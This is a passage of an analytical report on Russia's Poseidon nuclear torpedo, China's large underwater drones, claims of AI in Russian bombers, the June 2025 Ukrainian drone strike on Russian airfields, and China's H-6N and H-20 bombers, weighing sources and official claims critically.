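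### Whether anyone could stop it

Putin told the soldiers at the hospital that "interception is impossible", as quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Putin boasts of new nuclear weapons amid Western sanctions* (2025). Covert Shores calls a weapon that can travel at 70 knots and reach a depth of 1,000 metres almost untouchable by existing torpedoes. Most torpedoes are slower, and many cannot dive that deep.

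A slower torpedo can still hit a faster target if it starts in front. It can succeed only if

sin θ ≤ u/v

where θ is the angle between the drone's course and the line from the drone to the torpedo, u is the torpedo's speed and v the drone's. A 50-knot torpedo could intercept a 65-knot Poseidon from anywhere within about 50 degrees of its bow, provided that it had enough range and could reach the right depth. The defender would therefore need to know the drone's course early enough to put an aircraft or ship ahead of it.

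A vehicle moving at 60 or 70 knots is likely to be very noisy, which would help the defender. Deep water reduces the noise from bubbles that form around a fast propeller, but not the noise from the machinery or from water rushing over the hull. In much of the temperate ocean, a depth of 1,000 metres is close to the layer that carries low-frequency sound farthest. The United States has used microphones on the seabed to listen for Soviet and Russian submarines since the 1950s, and such a network would have a good chance of detecting the drone and working out its course over days of travel.

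Poseidon would be much quieter at low speed, and Boltenkov stresses how hard it would then be to find. But it would also need weeks to cross an ocean, and ordinary torpedoes could reach it. Russian claims of invulnerability tend to treat it as quiet and fast at the same time. Poseidon could move slowly through dangerous areas and speed up at the end, but by then it would probably be entering shallow water, where its diving depth no longer protects it.

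The defender could also attack the submarines before they launch. Western navies have long practised following Russian submarines, and satellites can show when Belgorod and Khabarovsk leave port. Covert Shores expects Poseidon to change the priorities of American and British submarine crews for this reason. Russia has only these two submarines to carry Poseidon, so losing one would remove half of the force.

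Stopping Poseidon would therefore be hard in practice, but not impossible. No country is known to have a defence built for the purpose, and a defender that stopped five out of six drones would still lose a port.

### What Russia wants it for

Russia's official explanation for Poseidon is assured retaliation, since missile defences cannot intercept a torpedo. Nilsen likewise calls it a second-strike weapon, for use after the first exchange of warheads. Its slowness suits this purpose, because it matters little whether retaliation takes thirty minutes or three days. Like Avangard, the project began before the United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002. But preliminary work started around the time of Ronald Reagan's plan for defences in space, so fear of missile defence could still have been the original motive.

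Russian officials also use Poseidon to frighten other countries. In July 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, said Moscow should make living conditions in Britain as hard as possible and that Poseidon was best suited to this, according to the state broadcaster's report *На Западе слова Путина о "Посейдоне" восприняли как предупреждение* (Захарова, 2026). A weapon that could poison a coast is useful for such threats even if it never enters service, which may explain why Russian media keep repeating the tsunami story. These threats are not evidence against the retaliation motive, since the weapon can serve both purposes.

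Russia may also have developed Poseidon to trade it away, for instance in return for limits on American missile defences. Few submarines can carry it, so the other side could check fairly easily that Russia had given it up. There is little direct evidence that this was Russia's aim, and two decades of work, a new class of submarine and a base in Kamchatka would be an expensive way to obtain a bargaining chip. Russia might still be willing to trade the programme away once it exists.

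Prestige is easier to document as a motive. Kristensen and colleagues list it among the motives for Russia's nuclear modernisation as a whole, and Putin regularly says that no other country has anything like Poseidon. He made the October 2025 announcement to wounded soldiers, which suggests that it was partly meant for Russians. According to Ukrainska Pravda, he told them that the new weapons mattered to people at the front who wondered what they were fighting for.

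The main objection to the programme is that Russia does not need it. Russia has about 704 nuclear warheads deployed on submarines and more on land, while the United States has only a few dozen interceptors against long-range missiles. Building Khabarovsk to carry Poseidon also uses resources that could go to missile submarines. A Borei submarine carries 16 missiles with four to six warheads each, or 64 to 96 in total, which can reach their targets in about half an hour. Khabarovsk, which has a shortened version of the same hull, carries six torpedoes that take days to arrive and can hit only targets near the sea.

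The Russian reply is that American defences could grow, and Boltenkov describes Poseidon as a guarantee that retaliation would still get through. This is a reasonable argument for having a second kind of weapon that does not depend on missiles, but a weaker one for Poseidon as Russia is building it. To guarantee retaliation, Russia would need at least one Poseidon submarine at sea at all times, as Izvestia's experts acknowledge, and two submarines that share a base will struggle to provide that. Until more are in service, a surprise attack on Kamchatka could destroy the whole force in port. Russia's ballistic missile submarines would be more likely to survive because there are many more of them, divided between two fleets.

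## China's large underwater drones

China is testing more kinds of large underwater drone than any other country. In September 2025 it paraded one that resembled Poseidon closely enough that several news outlets called it nuclear-capable. No public evidence shows that any of these drones has a nuclear warhead or a reactor. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from one analyst, H. I. Sutton, who runs the website Covert Shores and writes for the trade publication Naval News.

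### From 5 metres to more than 40

China unveiled its first large naval drone, the HSU-001, in 2019. It is only 5 metres long. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026, *China's Undersea Strategy*) described it as a surveillance craft that might also lay a few mines. The head of US naval intelligence gave the same commission a similar assessment (Brookes, 2026, *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes*).

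The navy soon had larger drones. Satellite images show two at Sanya naval base, on the island of Hainan, from spring 2021, according to Naval News' *China's New Extra-Large Submarine Drones Revealed*. In 2024 a Chinese company exhibited a model of the torpedo-carrying UUV-300 in Malaysia. On 3 September 2025 China paraded two types about 20 metres long, the AJX002 and the HSU100. Sutton had already estimated their size from rehearsal photographs by comparing them with the tank transporters towing them, according to Naval News' *What The World Is About To Learn About China's Extra-Large Underwater Drones*.

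The largest craft are twice as long, and China has never shown them publicly. Naval News' *China Moves Two Super-Sized 'XXL' Uncrewed Submarines To South China Sea* reports that China is testing two designs off Hainan, where floating docks hide them from view. Naval News first took one for an ordinary submarine, but later inferred from the way China houses and launches them that neither has a crew. The inference is reasonable because China's state shipbuilder has displayed a model of a very large diesel-electric drone submarine (TWZ's *Giant Uncrewed Submarine Put Forward By Chinese Shipbuilder*). The shipbuilder's list of missions includes attacking ships, laying mines, supporting special forces and releasing smaller drones.

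The table also draws on two other articles by Sutton, *China Is About To Go Public On Its Massive XLUUV Programme* (Covert Shores) and *China's New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan* (Naval News).

| Drone | Length and diameter | Propulsion | Range | Likely mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSU-001 | 5 m × 1 m (Horowitz) | Diesel-electric (Horowitz) | No figure | Surveillance (Horowitz; Brookes) |
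| UUV-300 | 11.5 m × 1.6 m (Horowitz) | Diesel engine and lithium batteries (Horowitz) | 834 km (Horowitz) | Torpedo attack, among others (Horowitz; Brookes) |
| AJX002 | 18–20 m × 1.1–1.2 m (Covert Shores) | Probably batteries (Naval News) | About 1,800 km, perhaps more (Naval News) | Minelaying (official parade commentary) |
| HSU100 | About as long as the AJX002, with twice the diameter (Naval News) | Power source unknown | No figure | Surveillance (Horowitz) |
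| Two unnamed types | 40–42 m long (Naval News) | Unknown, perhaps diesel generators and batteries (Naval News) | 18,500 km (Horowitz) | Surveillance, mines, torpedoes (Horowitz) |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The range given for the AJX002 assumes that batteries fill about half the hull, and is based on a comparison with a Norwegian drone of similar diameter and half the length. Horowitz also gives the AJX002 a likely top speed of 30 knots. The drone could not cover its full range at that speed, because the energy needed to travel a kilometre rises roughly with the square of the speed. A battery that lasts 1,800 kilometres at 5 knots would last only about 50 kilometres at 30 knots. For the largest craft, Horowitz doesn't say where the range comes from, and writes that at least one of them appeared in the parade. The claim about the parade is probably a mistake, since even the 20-metre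 drones barely fitted on their transporters.

China appears to be building ships that could release short-range drones far from its coast, so a drone's own range may soon matter less. A 200-metre ship under construction in Shanghai has a large hangar and an opening at the stern with no floor, through which a cradle could lower a drone into the water, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Potential Mothership for Underwater Drones Sparks Speculation* (2026). Trevithick's *New Evidence China Is Building A Massive Mothership For Drone Submarines* (2026) describes later satellite images of such a cradle beside the ship. Rogoway's *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges* (2026) reports that a shipyard in Guangzhou has built a smaller version.

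### How the AJX002 became "nuclear-capable"

After the parade, the BBC's security correspondent, Frank Gardner, called the AJX002 a "nuclear-capable drone" in *'A clear message to Trump'*, without giving evidence. A graphic in another BBC article, *What new weapons on show at huge parade say about China's military strength*, used the same label, although the text beside it suggested the drone was for surveillance and reconnaissance. Fox News repeated the label in a passage that cites the BBC. The think tank RUSI reproduced Gardner's paragraph on its website because the paragraph mentions a RUSI expert, Sidharth Kaushal. This makes the claim look like RUSI's own, but Gardner had cited Kaushal only on two hypersonic missiles.

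The phrase was in use before the parade. Its two earliest known uses are in Army Recognition's *China Prepares Debut of New Giant Unmanned Underwater Vehicle in Upcoming Parade* (2025), an undated article about photographs from 16 August, and India.com's *US, Japan, Russia to be shaken; China to debut its powerful weapon* (2025), published on 21 August. Either article could have come first, and there may be earlier uses. Both use "nuclear" for the propulsion as well as the payload, and India.com calls the drone "nuclear-powered and nuclear-capable".

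Only Army Recognition offers an argument, mostly about propulsion. The drone has a pump jet (a shrouded propeller that works best at high speed) and no mast to supply air to a diesel engine. Army Recognition says these features support the idea that it has a reactor. But batteries don't need air either, and Naval News thinks the AJX002 runs on them. Covert Shores found no clear sign of nuclear power and noted that the drone closely matches one China had already tested at Sanya. According to Naval News, the drones in those tests were almost certainly not nuclear-powered.

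The main evidence that the AJX002 has a nuclear warhead is its resemblance to Russia's Poseidon. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express compared the two on 18 August, as Khomenko reported in *New Chinese Underwater Drones Resemble Russia's Poseidon "Doomsday" Torpedo*. Sutton had expected the comparison and called it "too much of a leap". The two are about the same length, but Poseidon has a reported diameter of 2 metres, which makes the AJX002's cross-sectional area only about a third of Poseidon's.

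The AJX002 could probably carry a nuclear warhead. Covert Shores estimates that its front section has room for a heavyweight torpedo or a cruise missile, and both superpowers had nuclear torpedoes during the Cold War. The BBC's label may be right in this loose sense, but it would also fit almost any submarine with torpedo tubes, so it is not evidence of what China intends.

According to Naval News, China's official parade commentary called the AJX002 an "unmanned mine-laying system" and said that the drones on display could covertly lay weapons for a blockade. The announcer also introduced nuclear and conventional weapons separately. *Nuclear Weapons At China's 2025 Victory Day Parade*, by the Federation of American Scientists, lists five systems in the nuclear group, all of them missiles.

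The AJX002's design fits the official description. It has no visible sensors for finding ships, only a small sonar in the nose for avoiding obstacles. It can't hover and probably needs hundreds of metres to turn, so Naval News expects it to lay deep-water mines well outside harbours. Poor manoeuvrability alone doesn't rule out a nuclear role, because a large nuclear warhead wouldn't need to enter a harbour either. The drone's range of 1,800 kilometres is a stronger reason to doubt that role. It is similar to the DF-17's range, and at 5 knots the drone would take eight days to reach targets that Chinese missiles can hit in minutes.

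Other analysts also mostly expect the drones to do conventional work. Brookes sees a "potential mining role" for the AJX002 and mentions nuclear deterrence only in connection with missile submarines. Janes expects reconnaissance, minelaying, anti-submarine warfare and perhaps strikes. Exner, in *Parsing China's Military Parade*, thinks the drones would suit a blockade or cutting seabed cables. Saalman's 2026 survey lists underwater drones among China's "nuclear and nuclear-related" systems, but Saalman suggests they would gather intelligence, lay mines and hunt submarines.

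### A Chinese proposal for a reactor-driven torpedo

One Chinese design resembles Poseidon, but it exists only on paper. Guo Jian of the China Institute of Atomic Energy published the concept, a torpedo with a disposable reactor, in July 2022 in a journal run by the country's biggest naval contractor. According to Chen's *Chinese scientists plan 'disposable' nuclear reactor for long-range torpedo*, the reactor would drive the torpedo at more than 30 knots for 200 hours, long enough to travel about 11,000 kilometres. The torpedo would then drop the reactor on the seabed and switch to a battery to attack with conventional weapons.

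Guo contrasted the design with Poseidon and wrote that the new torpedo could serve as a conventional force "rather than as a nuclear missile", according to The Defense Post. The same article says the torpedo could also carry out nuclear strikes, which seems to contradict that quotation. Asia Times quotes Guo as listing "strategic strike" among the possible uses of such vehicles. In Chinese military writing, "strategic" often, but not always, implies nuclear weapons, so the phrase is at most a hint that Guo had a nuclear version in mind.

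The concept is weak evidence of a weapons programme because it appeared in a technical journal and nobody has reported a prototype. Pekingnology's *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post* criticises the newspaper, which publicised the concept, for often presenting early concepts as finished systems. The British think tank BASIC disputes Guo's description of the reactor as a "clean asset", because the fuel is somewhat radioactive even before the reactor starts, and the design omits much of the shielding.

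Guo's torpedo would fit a standard tube, about 53 centimetres wide, but the AJX002 is a different vehicle and more than twice as wide. When the AJX002 appeared in parade rehearsals, Militarnyi's *China to Unveil Giant Sea Drone at Beijing Parade* and Army Recognition both described it using details of Guo's concept. The 30-knot speed that Horowitz gives for the AJX002 may have come from the same mix-up.

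### What the drones have to do alone

Navigation is easier for the AJX002 than for Poseidon, and the methods it could use do not require machine learning. The Taiwan Strait is mostly less than 100 metres deep, so a drone there stays close enough to the seabed to measure its speed by sonar. An error of 0.1 per cent would put it less than 2 kilometres off after 1,800 kilometres. It could also surface for a satellite fix, since a small dome on its back is probably an antenna, according to Naval News.

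Avoiding obstacles doesn't require it either, but the drone has to see them in time. To move sideways by a distance w while turning in a circle of radius R, it must travel forward by

d = √(2Rw − w²)

A drone with a turning radius of 300 metres must start turning about 170 metres before an obstacle to move 50 metres sideways by the time it gets there. At 5 knots it covers that distance in about a minute, which is plenty of time for a fixed rule such as "turn away from the nearest echo".

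Identifying the source of a distant sound is much harder. A ship's propeller produces a tone at a frequency equal to its revolutions per second times its number of blades, so a five-bladed propeller turning at 90 revolutions per minute produces a tone of 7.5 hertz. Software can look for such tones with fixed rules, but quiet submarines, background noise and changes in the water make the patterns hard to describe in advance. A neural network can learn the patterns from recordings if its designers have enough of them, but they have the fewest recordings of an enemy's newest submarines.

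The AJX002 has no sonar suited to this task. The HSU100 has sonar along its sides, and Naval News expects the 40-metre craft to need advanced AI to process their sonar data. This is a sensible guess given the size of the craft, but nobody outside China has seen the software.

Chinese researchers are interested in such software. *Discussion on the Requirements and Methods of Intelligent Decision-Making in Torpedo Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2024) considers how an underwater drone could make decisions during a torpedo attack. All five authors work at the Chinese navy's Submarine Academy, so the paper is better evidence of naval interest than a university paper would be, though not of what drones in service can do. The research base is large, with 159 underwater vehicle projects at more than 40 universities in 2019, according to a Chinese professional society that Horowitz cites. Saalman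 reports that the Shenyang Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has confirmed that it is developing extra-large drones.

The AJX002 is weak evidence for Saalman's 2020 claim that neural networks could make underwater drones more manoeuvrable, because the shape of its hull and fins limits its turns, and software can't change that shape.

### Signs that would point to a nuclear role

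The clearest sign would be warhead handling at a drone base. Since China appears to store most of its warheads separately, a nuclear drone unit would need a secure place to receive and fit them. This might appear on satellite images as a heavily protected building near the drones' quay, separate from the stores for ordinary mines and torpedoes. China's missile submarines left similar traces. In *New Chinese SSBN Deploys to Hainan Island*, Kristensen used a 2008 image to identify a sea entrance to an underground facility, about a dozen tunnels and a special pier at their base near Yulin.

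The drones' trials take place near the same base, so nuclear facilities in the area would suggest that the drones carry nuclear weapons only if they were at the drones' own berths. Extra fences and guards would also be some evidence, especially if they matched those at known warhead sites, but any navy guards a secret prototype. Secrecy alone can explain the floating docks off Hainan.

A nuclear role should also change who gives the orders. In a nuclear campaign, the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body, would probably send commands directly to the launch units, according to a US Air University study that Saalman cites. Strong evidence of a nuclear role would therefore be a drone unit with its own link to the Commission, or drones that could receive coded orders while submerged. Intelligence agencies might detect such links, but satellite photographs probably would not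 show them. The AJX002's antenna appears to work only at the surface, which would suit a minelayer better.

Chinese doctrine could also show that the drones have a nuclear role. Evidence would include a military textbook that assigned them to nuclear retaliation, an exercise with nuclear units, or a place in the nuclear part of a parade. Guo's paper is not doctrine, because a researcher at a nuclear institute does not decide what the navy's weapons are for. A reactor would not prove that a drone had a nuclear role either, since China's nuclear-powered attack submarines carry conventional weapons.

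No public source reports any of these signs for a Chinese drone. For the AJX002, that lack of reports is consistent with all the other evidence, including China's own description of the drone. It is less reassuring for the 40-metre craft, which are longer than Poseidon and whose purpose China has never stated.

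## Russia's bombers: the Tu-160M and the PAK DA

Russia flies three types of bomber that can carry nuclear weapons. The propeller-driven Tu-95MS and the supersonic Tu-160 have intercontinental range, while the smaller Tu-22M3 is meant for targets in Europe, Asia and the surrounding seas. The Tu-160M is a modernised Tu-160, and the PAK DA is a stealthy bomber that Russia is still developing. The bombers don't normally carry nuclear warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 200 are at the bomber bases, or 11 per cent of the strategic warheads Russia has deployed.

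### The general who said a bomber had AI

The unnamed "AI-equipped missile-carrying bomber" in Saalman's 2020 article was almost certainly the Tu-22M3M, an upgraded Tu-22M3, rather than the Tu-160M or the PAK DA. Two months after the article, the SIPRI study that Saalman co-wrote gave the Tu-22M3M as its example of a Russian bomber with AI. The study cited a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, *Russia's upgraded Tu-22M3 strategic missile-carrying bomber gets artificial intelligence*, whose headline is very close to Saalman's wording.

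Lieutenant-General Sergei Kobylash, the commander of Russia's Long-Range Aviation, said "This plane has artificial intelligence" at a ceremony in Kazan on 16 August 2018, when the factory rolled out the first upgraded aircraft. TASS did not explain what the AI did.

The aviation news site AINonline gives a fuller version of his remarks in *Upgraded 'Backfire' Rolled Out at Kazan* (2018). After calling the aircraft "a bomber with an artificial intellect", Kobylash said that many things in it were now digital, and that this improved its navigation and its use of bombs and missiles. The manufacturer promised a new information system with "functions of smart assistance to crew actions". That phrase is the most specific public description of the AI, but it could cover anything from software that suggests a new route to a screen that reminds the crew of the next checklist item.

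Tupolev, the company that designed the bomber, described the upgrade in more ordinary terms. Its announcement of the same day, published by Tatarstan's Ministry of Industry and Trade as *Kazan Aviation Plant handed over the first Tu-22M3M for testing* (2018), lists new equipment for navigation, communication, aiming, engine control and electronic warfare, which helps the aircraft defend itself, typically by jamming enemy radars. Nine days earlier, Tupolev's chief executive had told the state news agency TASS that the electronics were "absolutely new" (*Russia's upgraded strategic bomber to feature advanced avionics suite*). New digital electronics are a big improvement in a Soviet aircraft, and a general at a rollout ceremony might well call them artificial intelligence even if they include no machine learning.

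The SIPRI study was more cautious than Saalman's article. It found too little information to establish whether the bomber used AI and, if so, for what purpose and to what extent. It also inferred from the Russian military's stated priorities, such as analysing satellite images, that machine learning remained separate from nuclear delivery.

The study's table of AI in Russia's nuclear forces does not list a bomber. Under air-launched weapons, it lists "autonomous" guidance systems for hypersonic cruise missiles, which it describes as deployed, citing a manufacturer's product page from 2017. Every cruise missile guides itself after launch, so the word "autonomous" on a product page is very weak evidence of AI.

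Another Russian official had made a more modest claim about missiles. In July 2017 Boris Obnosov, head of the Tactical Missiles Corporation, said that work on AI for weapons had produced "certain successes" but would need several more years to achieve specific results, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. He was better placed than most to judge, because his company makes Russia's main air-launched cruise missiles.

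Russia has promised more for the PAK DA. Viktor Bondarev, then commander of the Aerospace Forces, reportedly said in 2017 that it would carry missiles with AI that could assess their surroundings and choose their own course, height and speed. Russian media have also reported, citing unnamed sources, that the bomber might be able to fly without a crew. These are plans for an unfinished aircraft, so they are weak evidence of what its software will do.

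### Late aircraft

The Tu-160 first flew in 1981. Russia decided in 2015 to build it again, and in January 2018 it ordered ten new Tu-160Ms for delivery by 2027. It is also rebuilding old Tu-160s to the new standard and calls these Tu-160Ms too, so the delivery of a "Tu-160M" doesn't always add an aircraft to the fleet.

The first entirely new Tu-160M flew in January 2022. Officials have since mentioned only a few deliveries a year, often counting new and rebuilt aircraft together. Kristensen and colleagues report significant delays to Russia's bomber upgrades. Russia now looks unlikely to have ten new aircraft by the end of 2027.

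According to AINonline, the Tu-160M's electronics are similar to the Tu-22M3M's. If the "smart assistance" Kobylash described exists, the larger Tu-160M may therefore have something like it. This is a guess, and Kobylash's claim was itself vague.

The PAK DA is further behind. It will be a subsonic flying wing, a shape that reflects little radar energy. The Washington Times quotes a Russian explanation for this choice, that nobody can build a missile-carrying bomber that is both supersonic and invisible to radar. Russian officials once expected the PAK DA to enter service in the mid-2020s, but in March 2026 Russia was still assembling the first prototype, which was for ground tests. The American B-21, also a stealthy flying wing, first flew almost a year after its public unveiling, and flight tests take years more. The PAK DA is therefore unlikely to be in service before the 2030s.

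### Missiles that do the dangerous part

Russia's long-range bombers rely on cruise missiles, so they don't have to fly over their targets. The ranges in the table are rough because published estimates differ widely.

| Missile | Warhead | Range | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kh-101 | Conventional | 2,500 km or more | Tu-95MS, Tu-160 |
| Kh-102 | Nuclear | 2,500 km or more | Tu-95MS, Tu-160 |
| Kh-55 | Nuclear, but removed from those fired at Ukraine | About 2,500 km | Tu-95MS, Tu-160 |
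| Kh-22 | Nuclear or conventional | Up to about 600 km | Tu-22M3 |
| Kh-32 | Conventional, perhaps also nuclear | Up to about 1,000 km | Tu-22M3M |

The Kh-102 is the nuclear version of the Kh-101. News reports often confuse the two because they look alike from outside. The Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, for example, calls the Kh-101 nuclear-capable. Kristensen and colleagues cite British intelligence reports that Russia has fired old Kh-55s at Ukraine with their nuclear warheads removed.

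A Kh-101 flies at roughly 720 kilometres per hour, so it needs about three and a half hours to cover 2,500 kilometres. A bomber above its base at Engels, on the Volga, is about 1,100 kilometres from Kyiv. It could fire at the city and land before the missile arrived. To strike the United States, the bomber would have to cross much of the Arctic before firing, but it could still turn back far from most of its targets.

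This limits what AI in the aircraft can change. Before launch, software could plan a route around enemy fighters, assign new targets to the missiles, run the jammers or spot a failing engine. After launch, the missile has to navigate on its own for hours and get past the defences around the target, so AI would mostly have to be in the missile to affect whether it gets through.

Much of the Kh-101's guidance works without machine learning. The missile reportedly combines motion sensors with satellite signals, and near the target it compares a camera's view of the ground with stored pictures. Engineers had built this kind of picture-matching by the 1980s, using fixed rules. Investigators in Ukraine have taken apart the electronics of Kh-101s that crashed or were shot down, so if Russia has added a neural network, outsiders may eventually find out. Those investigators have not had the chance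 to examine Avangard or Poseidon in the same way.

The AI claim concerns the Tu-22M3M, the bomber in which crew aids would be most useful, because its missiles have a shorter range and it has to fly closer to the enemy. On the day of Kobylash's speech, Bondarev, by then a senator, said the bomber would carry the Kh-32 and hypersonic missiles, according to TASS's *Russia’s upgraded strategic bomber to get hypersonic missiles*. A crew attacking a group of warships from several hundred kilometres away may have to deal with fighters, jamming and moving targets at once.

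### The Okhotnik unmanned aircraft

The S-70 Okhotnik is a large unmanned combat aircraft that first flew in 2019. Vasily Kashin, a Russian defence specialist, wrote in the SIPRI volume edited by Saalman that Russia planned to use it as the basic platform for bringing AI into air combat, perhaps leading to fully autonomous aircraft. He did not mention the Okhotnik having a nuclear role or supporting bombers, though he did describe Poseidon as a nuclear delivery system.

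In the same volume, Saalman wrote that Russia aimed more clearly than China to use unmanned vehicles "transiting sea, air and space" to carry nuclear weapons. The two sources cited for this claim are a congressional report on hypersonic weapons and an article about Poseidon, so the claim is not evidence about unmanned aircraft such as the Okhotnik.

The little hardware evidence available points to conventional weapons. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down an Okhotnik over eastern Ukraine, apparently because its operators had lost control of it, and the wreckage included parts of a conventional glide bomb. An aircraft that its operators can lose control of would be a poor choice for carrying a nuclear weapon. Russia also seems to be putting its effort into other weapons. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that the Russian military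 is gradually moving towards autonomous decision-making, particularly "at the tactical edge", meaning in the weapons front-line units use.

### The drone strike of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked four Russian airfields with small drones smuggled into the country in trucks and launched from nearby. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine destroys strategic bombers Moscow cannot replace* calls them "AI drones" and reports that the operation took a year and a half to plan. People steered the drones over mobile-phone networks, but Ukraine's security service said that software took over when some drones lost contact. Ukraine reportedly used Soviet bombers in a museum to prepare for the attack, and could have trained the software on them to recognise what to aim at. The drones may therefore have used more machine learning than the bombers they hit.

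Estimates of the damage vary a lot. Euromaidan Press reported that Russia had lost more than 40 aircraft, a figure that combines destroyed and damaged ones. On the afternoon of the attack, United24 Media listed the losses that open-source images appeared to confirm:

- At Olenya, in the Arctic, two Tu-95MS bombers destroyed and two damaged, and one transport aircraft destroyed.
- At Belaya, in Siberia, three Tu-95MS and two Tu-22M3 bombers damaged.

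That makes nine bombers, but more images appeared after this count. American officials later estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, which is probably more accurate than either earlier figure. Ukraine said it had also attacked Tu-160s, but no satellite image or video shows that it destroyed one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*.

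Russia cannot replace the destroyed aircraft with new ones of the same type, because it stopped building both the Tu-95MS and the Tu-22M3 in the early 1990s. New Tu-160Ms could eventually fill the gap, but building ten would take years at the current pace.

After the attack Russia spread its bombers out. Satellite images reportedly showed Tu-160s at Anadyr, in the far north-east, more than 6,000 kilometres from their home base on the Volga. Dispersal makes it harder to hit many bombers at once, but an aircraft at Anadyr needs more than seven hours to get back to the Volga. It also can't be used for nuclear retaliation without warheads, which Russia keeps in storage. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that arming the bombers would take hours or days, and it would take longer if the warheads first had to be moved to a remote airfield.

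Russia's bombers are more vulnerable on the ground than its submarines, which can hide, or its silo-based missiles, which are protected by thick concrete. A parked bomber survives only if it takes off before the attack arrives. Early-warning radars and satellites can provide time for that against missiles from another continent, but not against drones launched from a truck a few kilometres away. Crew aids and self-defence jammers don't help against such drones either, because the parked aircraft is empty and its systems are off. Hangars, nets and guards would do more to protect these bombers than any AI in the cockpit.

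The United States has the same weakness. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said the day after the strike that Americans might wonder what they would do in Russia's place, according to the Arms Control Association.

The attack did much less damage to Russia's ability to retaliate. Even if Russia lost every bomber, it would still have about 1,600 warheads deployed on submarines and land-based missiles. The bombers matter more to the conventional war. They fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, which gave Ukraine a strong reason to attack them whatever their nuclear role.

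Russia's published nuclear policy could still have covered the strike. The 2024 version, as Kristensen and colleagues summarise it, allows nuclear use if an adversary attacks critical military infrastructure and so disrupts the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The strike arguably did not meet this condition, because the loss of some ten bombers had not seriously weakened that response. Another condition, a massive launch of aircraft, missiles and drones across the border, would not apply to drones launched inside Russia. Russia answered with conventional missiles and drones. A similar attack on submarines in port or on early-warning radars would more plausibly meet the first condition.

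## China's bombers and unmanned combat aircraft

China's bombers lost their nuclear role for decades, while Russia's have had one since early in the Cold War. China has now restored the role to one type, the H-6N. Its planned stealth bomber, the H-20, has not yet appeared in public, but several of its unmanned combat aircraft are already flying. Saalman's 2026 survey links AI to both bombers and to one of the drones, the GJ-11, but the articles it cites do not support these links.

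### The H-6N and its missile

Chinese aircraft dropped at least 12 of the nuclear weapons that China tested between 1965 and 1979, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The air force's nuclear mission then lapsed, because China's missiles improved and its old bombers were unlikely to be much use in a nuclear war. In 2018 the Pentagon reported that the air force had a nuclear mission again.

The H-6 descends from the Soviet Tu-16, which first flew in 1952. China has hundreds of H-6s in more than eight variants, but Kristensen and colleagues consider only the H-6N nuclear-capable. Its designers removed the bomb bay, added a probe for refuelling in flight, and equipped the aircraft to carry one very large ballistic missile under the fuselage. Without a bomb bay, the H-6N can't drop ordinary nuclear bombs. Kristensen and colleagues used to think that China kept a few such bombs for emergencies,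 but now believe it has none.

The missile is the JingLei-1, or JL-1, which is unrelated to the JL-2 and JL-3 submarine missiles. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in August 2024 that China had deployed it, after at least five tests. Outside estimates put its range at around 3,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from the Chinese mainland to Guam. Hawaii is some 8,000 kilometres from the mainland, so an H-6N would have to fly about 5,000 kilometres over the Pacific to hit it, and would need refuelling to do so. In June 2026, China released its first footage of an H-6N refuelling from a tanker (Liang, 2026, *Official PLA Y-20 promo video debuts rare footage of H-6N aerial refueling*). General Stephen Davis, who commands America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, described China as "a regional bomber force at best" in TWZ's *China “Just Not There Yet” On H-20 Stealth Bomber*.

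China's DF-26 missiles can already reach Guam with nuclear warheads. The H-6N adds another way to survive an attack, since a bomber can leave its base on warning and fire from a direction the defender did not expect.

Kristensen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the bombers' missile is nuclear. In their introduction they mention an air-launched missile that "might have nuclear capability", but in their section on bombers they call the JL-1 a nuclear weapons system and assign up to 20 of them to 20 aircraft. The cautious wording may be left over from an earlier edition. The description in the bomber section has better support, because China put the JL-1 in the nuclear group at its September 2025 parade.

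That settles what the JL-1 can carry, but a particular H-6N may be carrying a different missile. In August 2026, Chinese state television showed an H-6N with a single large missile in a documentary about joint operations that also covered strikes on enemy ships. A Chinese expert said it could be a ballistic missile for attacking ships or ground targets (Liang, 2026, *PLA documentary debuts H-6N bomber carrying single large missile*). An anti-ship missile would most likely be conventional. The expert was interpreting pictures, so this is weak evidence that a conventional version exists, but TWZ notes that nobody outside China knows how many types of missile the H-6N can carry. A radar operator who saw an H-6N approaching could not tell which type it was carrying.

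The force is small, as twenty warheads would be about 3 per cent of the 620 that Kristensen and colleagues estimate China has. The only air force unit with a publicly known nuclear mission is the 106th Brigade at Neixiang, in Henan province, where China has dug mountain tunnels wide enough for the bombers. Similar construction at Lu'an, further east, could mean a second nuclear base, and recent images show H-6Ns there. But Lu'an has neither a nearby air-defence site like Neixiang's nor a special hangar area connected to a tunnel.

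Some analysts think that China's other H-6s may have nuclear weapons too. In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) argues that the Pentagon has long underestimated China's arsenal and writes that senior American generals have reported nuclear-capable Chinese cruise missiles. Japan's defence ministry wrote in 2023 that H-6 bombers were believed to be able to carry such missiles. Kristensen and colleagues reply that the Pentagon made a similar claim in 2018 and never substantiated it, and they count no nuclear cruise missiles in China's active stockpile. The public evidence better supports their view, though outsiders would find it hard to notice a nuclear cruise missile that looked like a conventional one.

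### The H-20 has yet to appear

Work on the H-20 reportedly began in the early 2000s. The Pentagon expected it to be a stealthy flying wing with a range of more than 10,000 kilometres that could carry nuclear or conventional weapons. From the late 2010s Chinese officials and state media often suggested that it was about to appear. NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, recounts that Wang Wei, a deputy commander of the air force, was still hinting at this after one of China's annual parliamentary sessions. Such hints have since become rare.

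American officials have also become more doubtful about the H-20. In 2024 an unnamed intelligence official said its designers had run into many engineering problems, and the Pentagon wrote that the bomber might debut "sometime in the next decade". Davis said in January 2026 that the Chinese were "just not there yet". Videos on social media purportedly show the H-20 in flight, but nobody has authenticated them.

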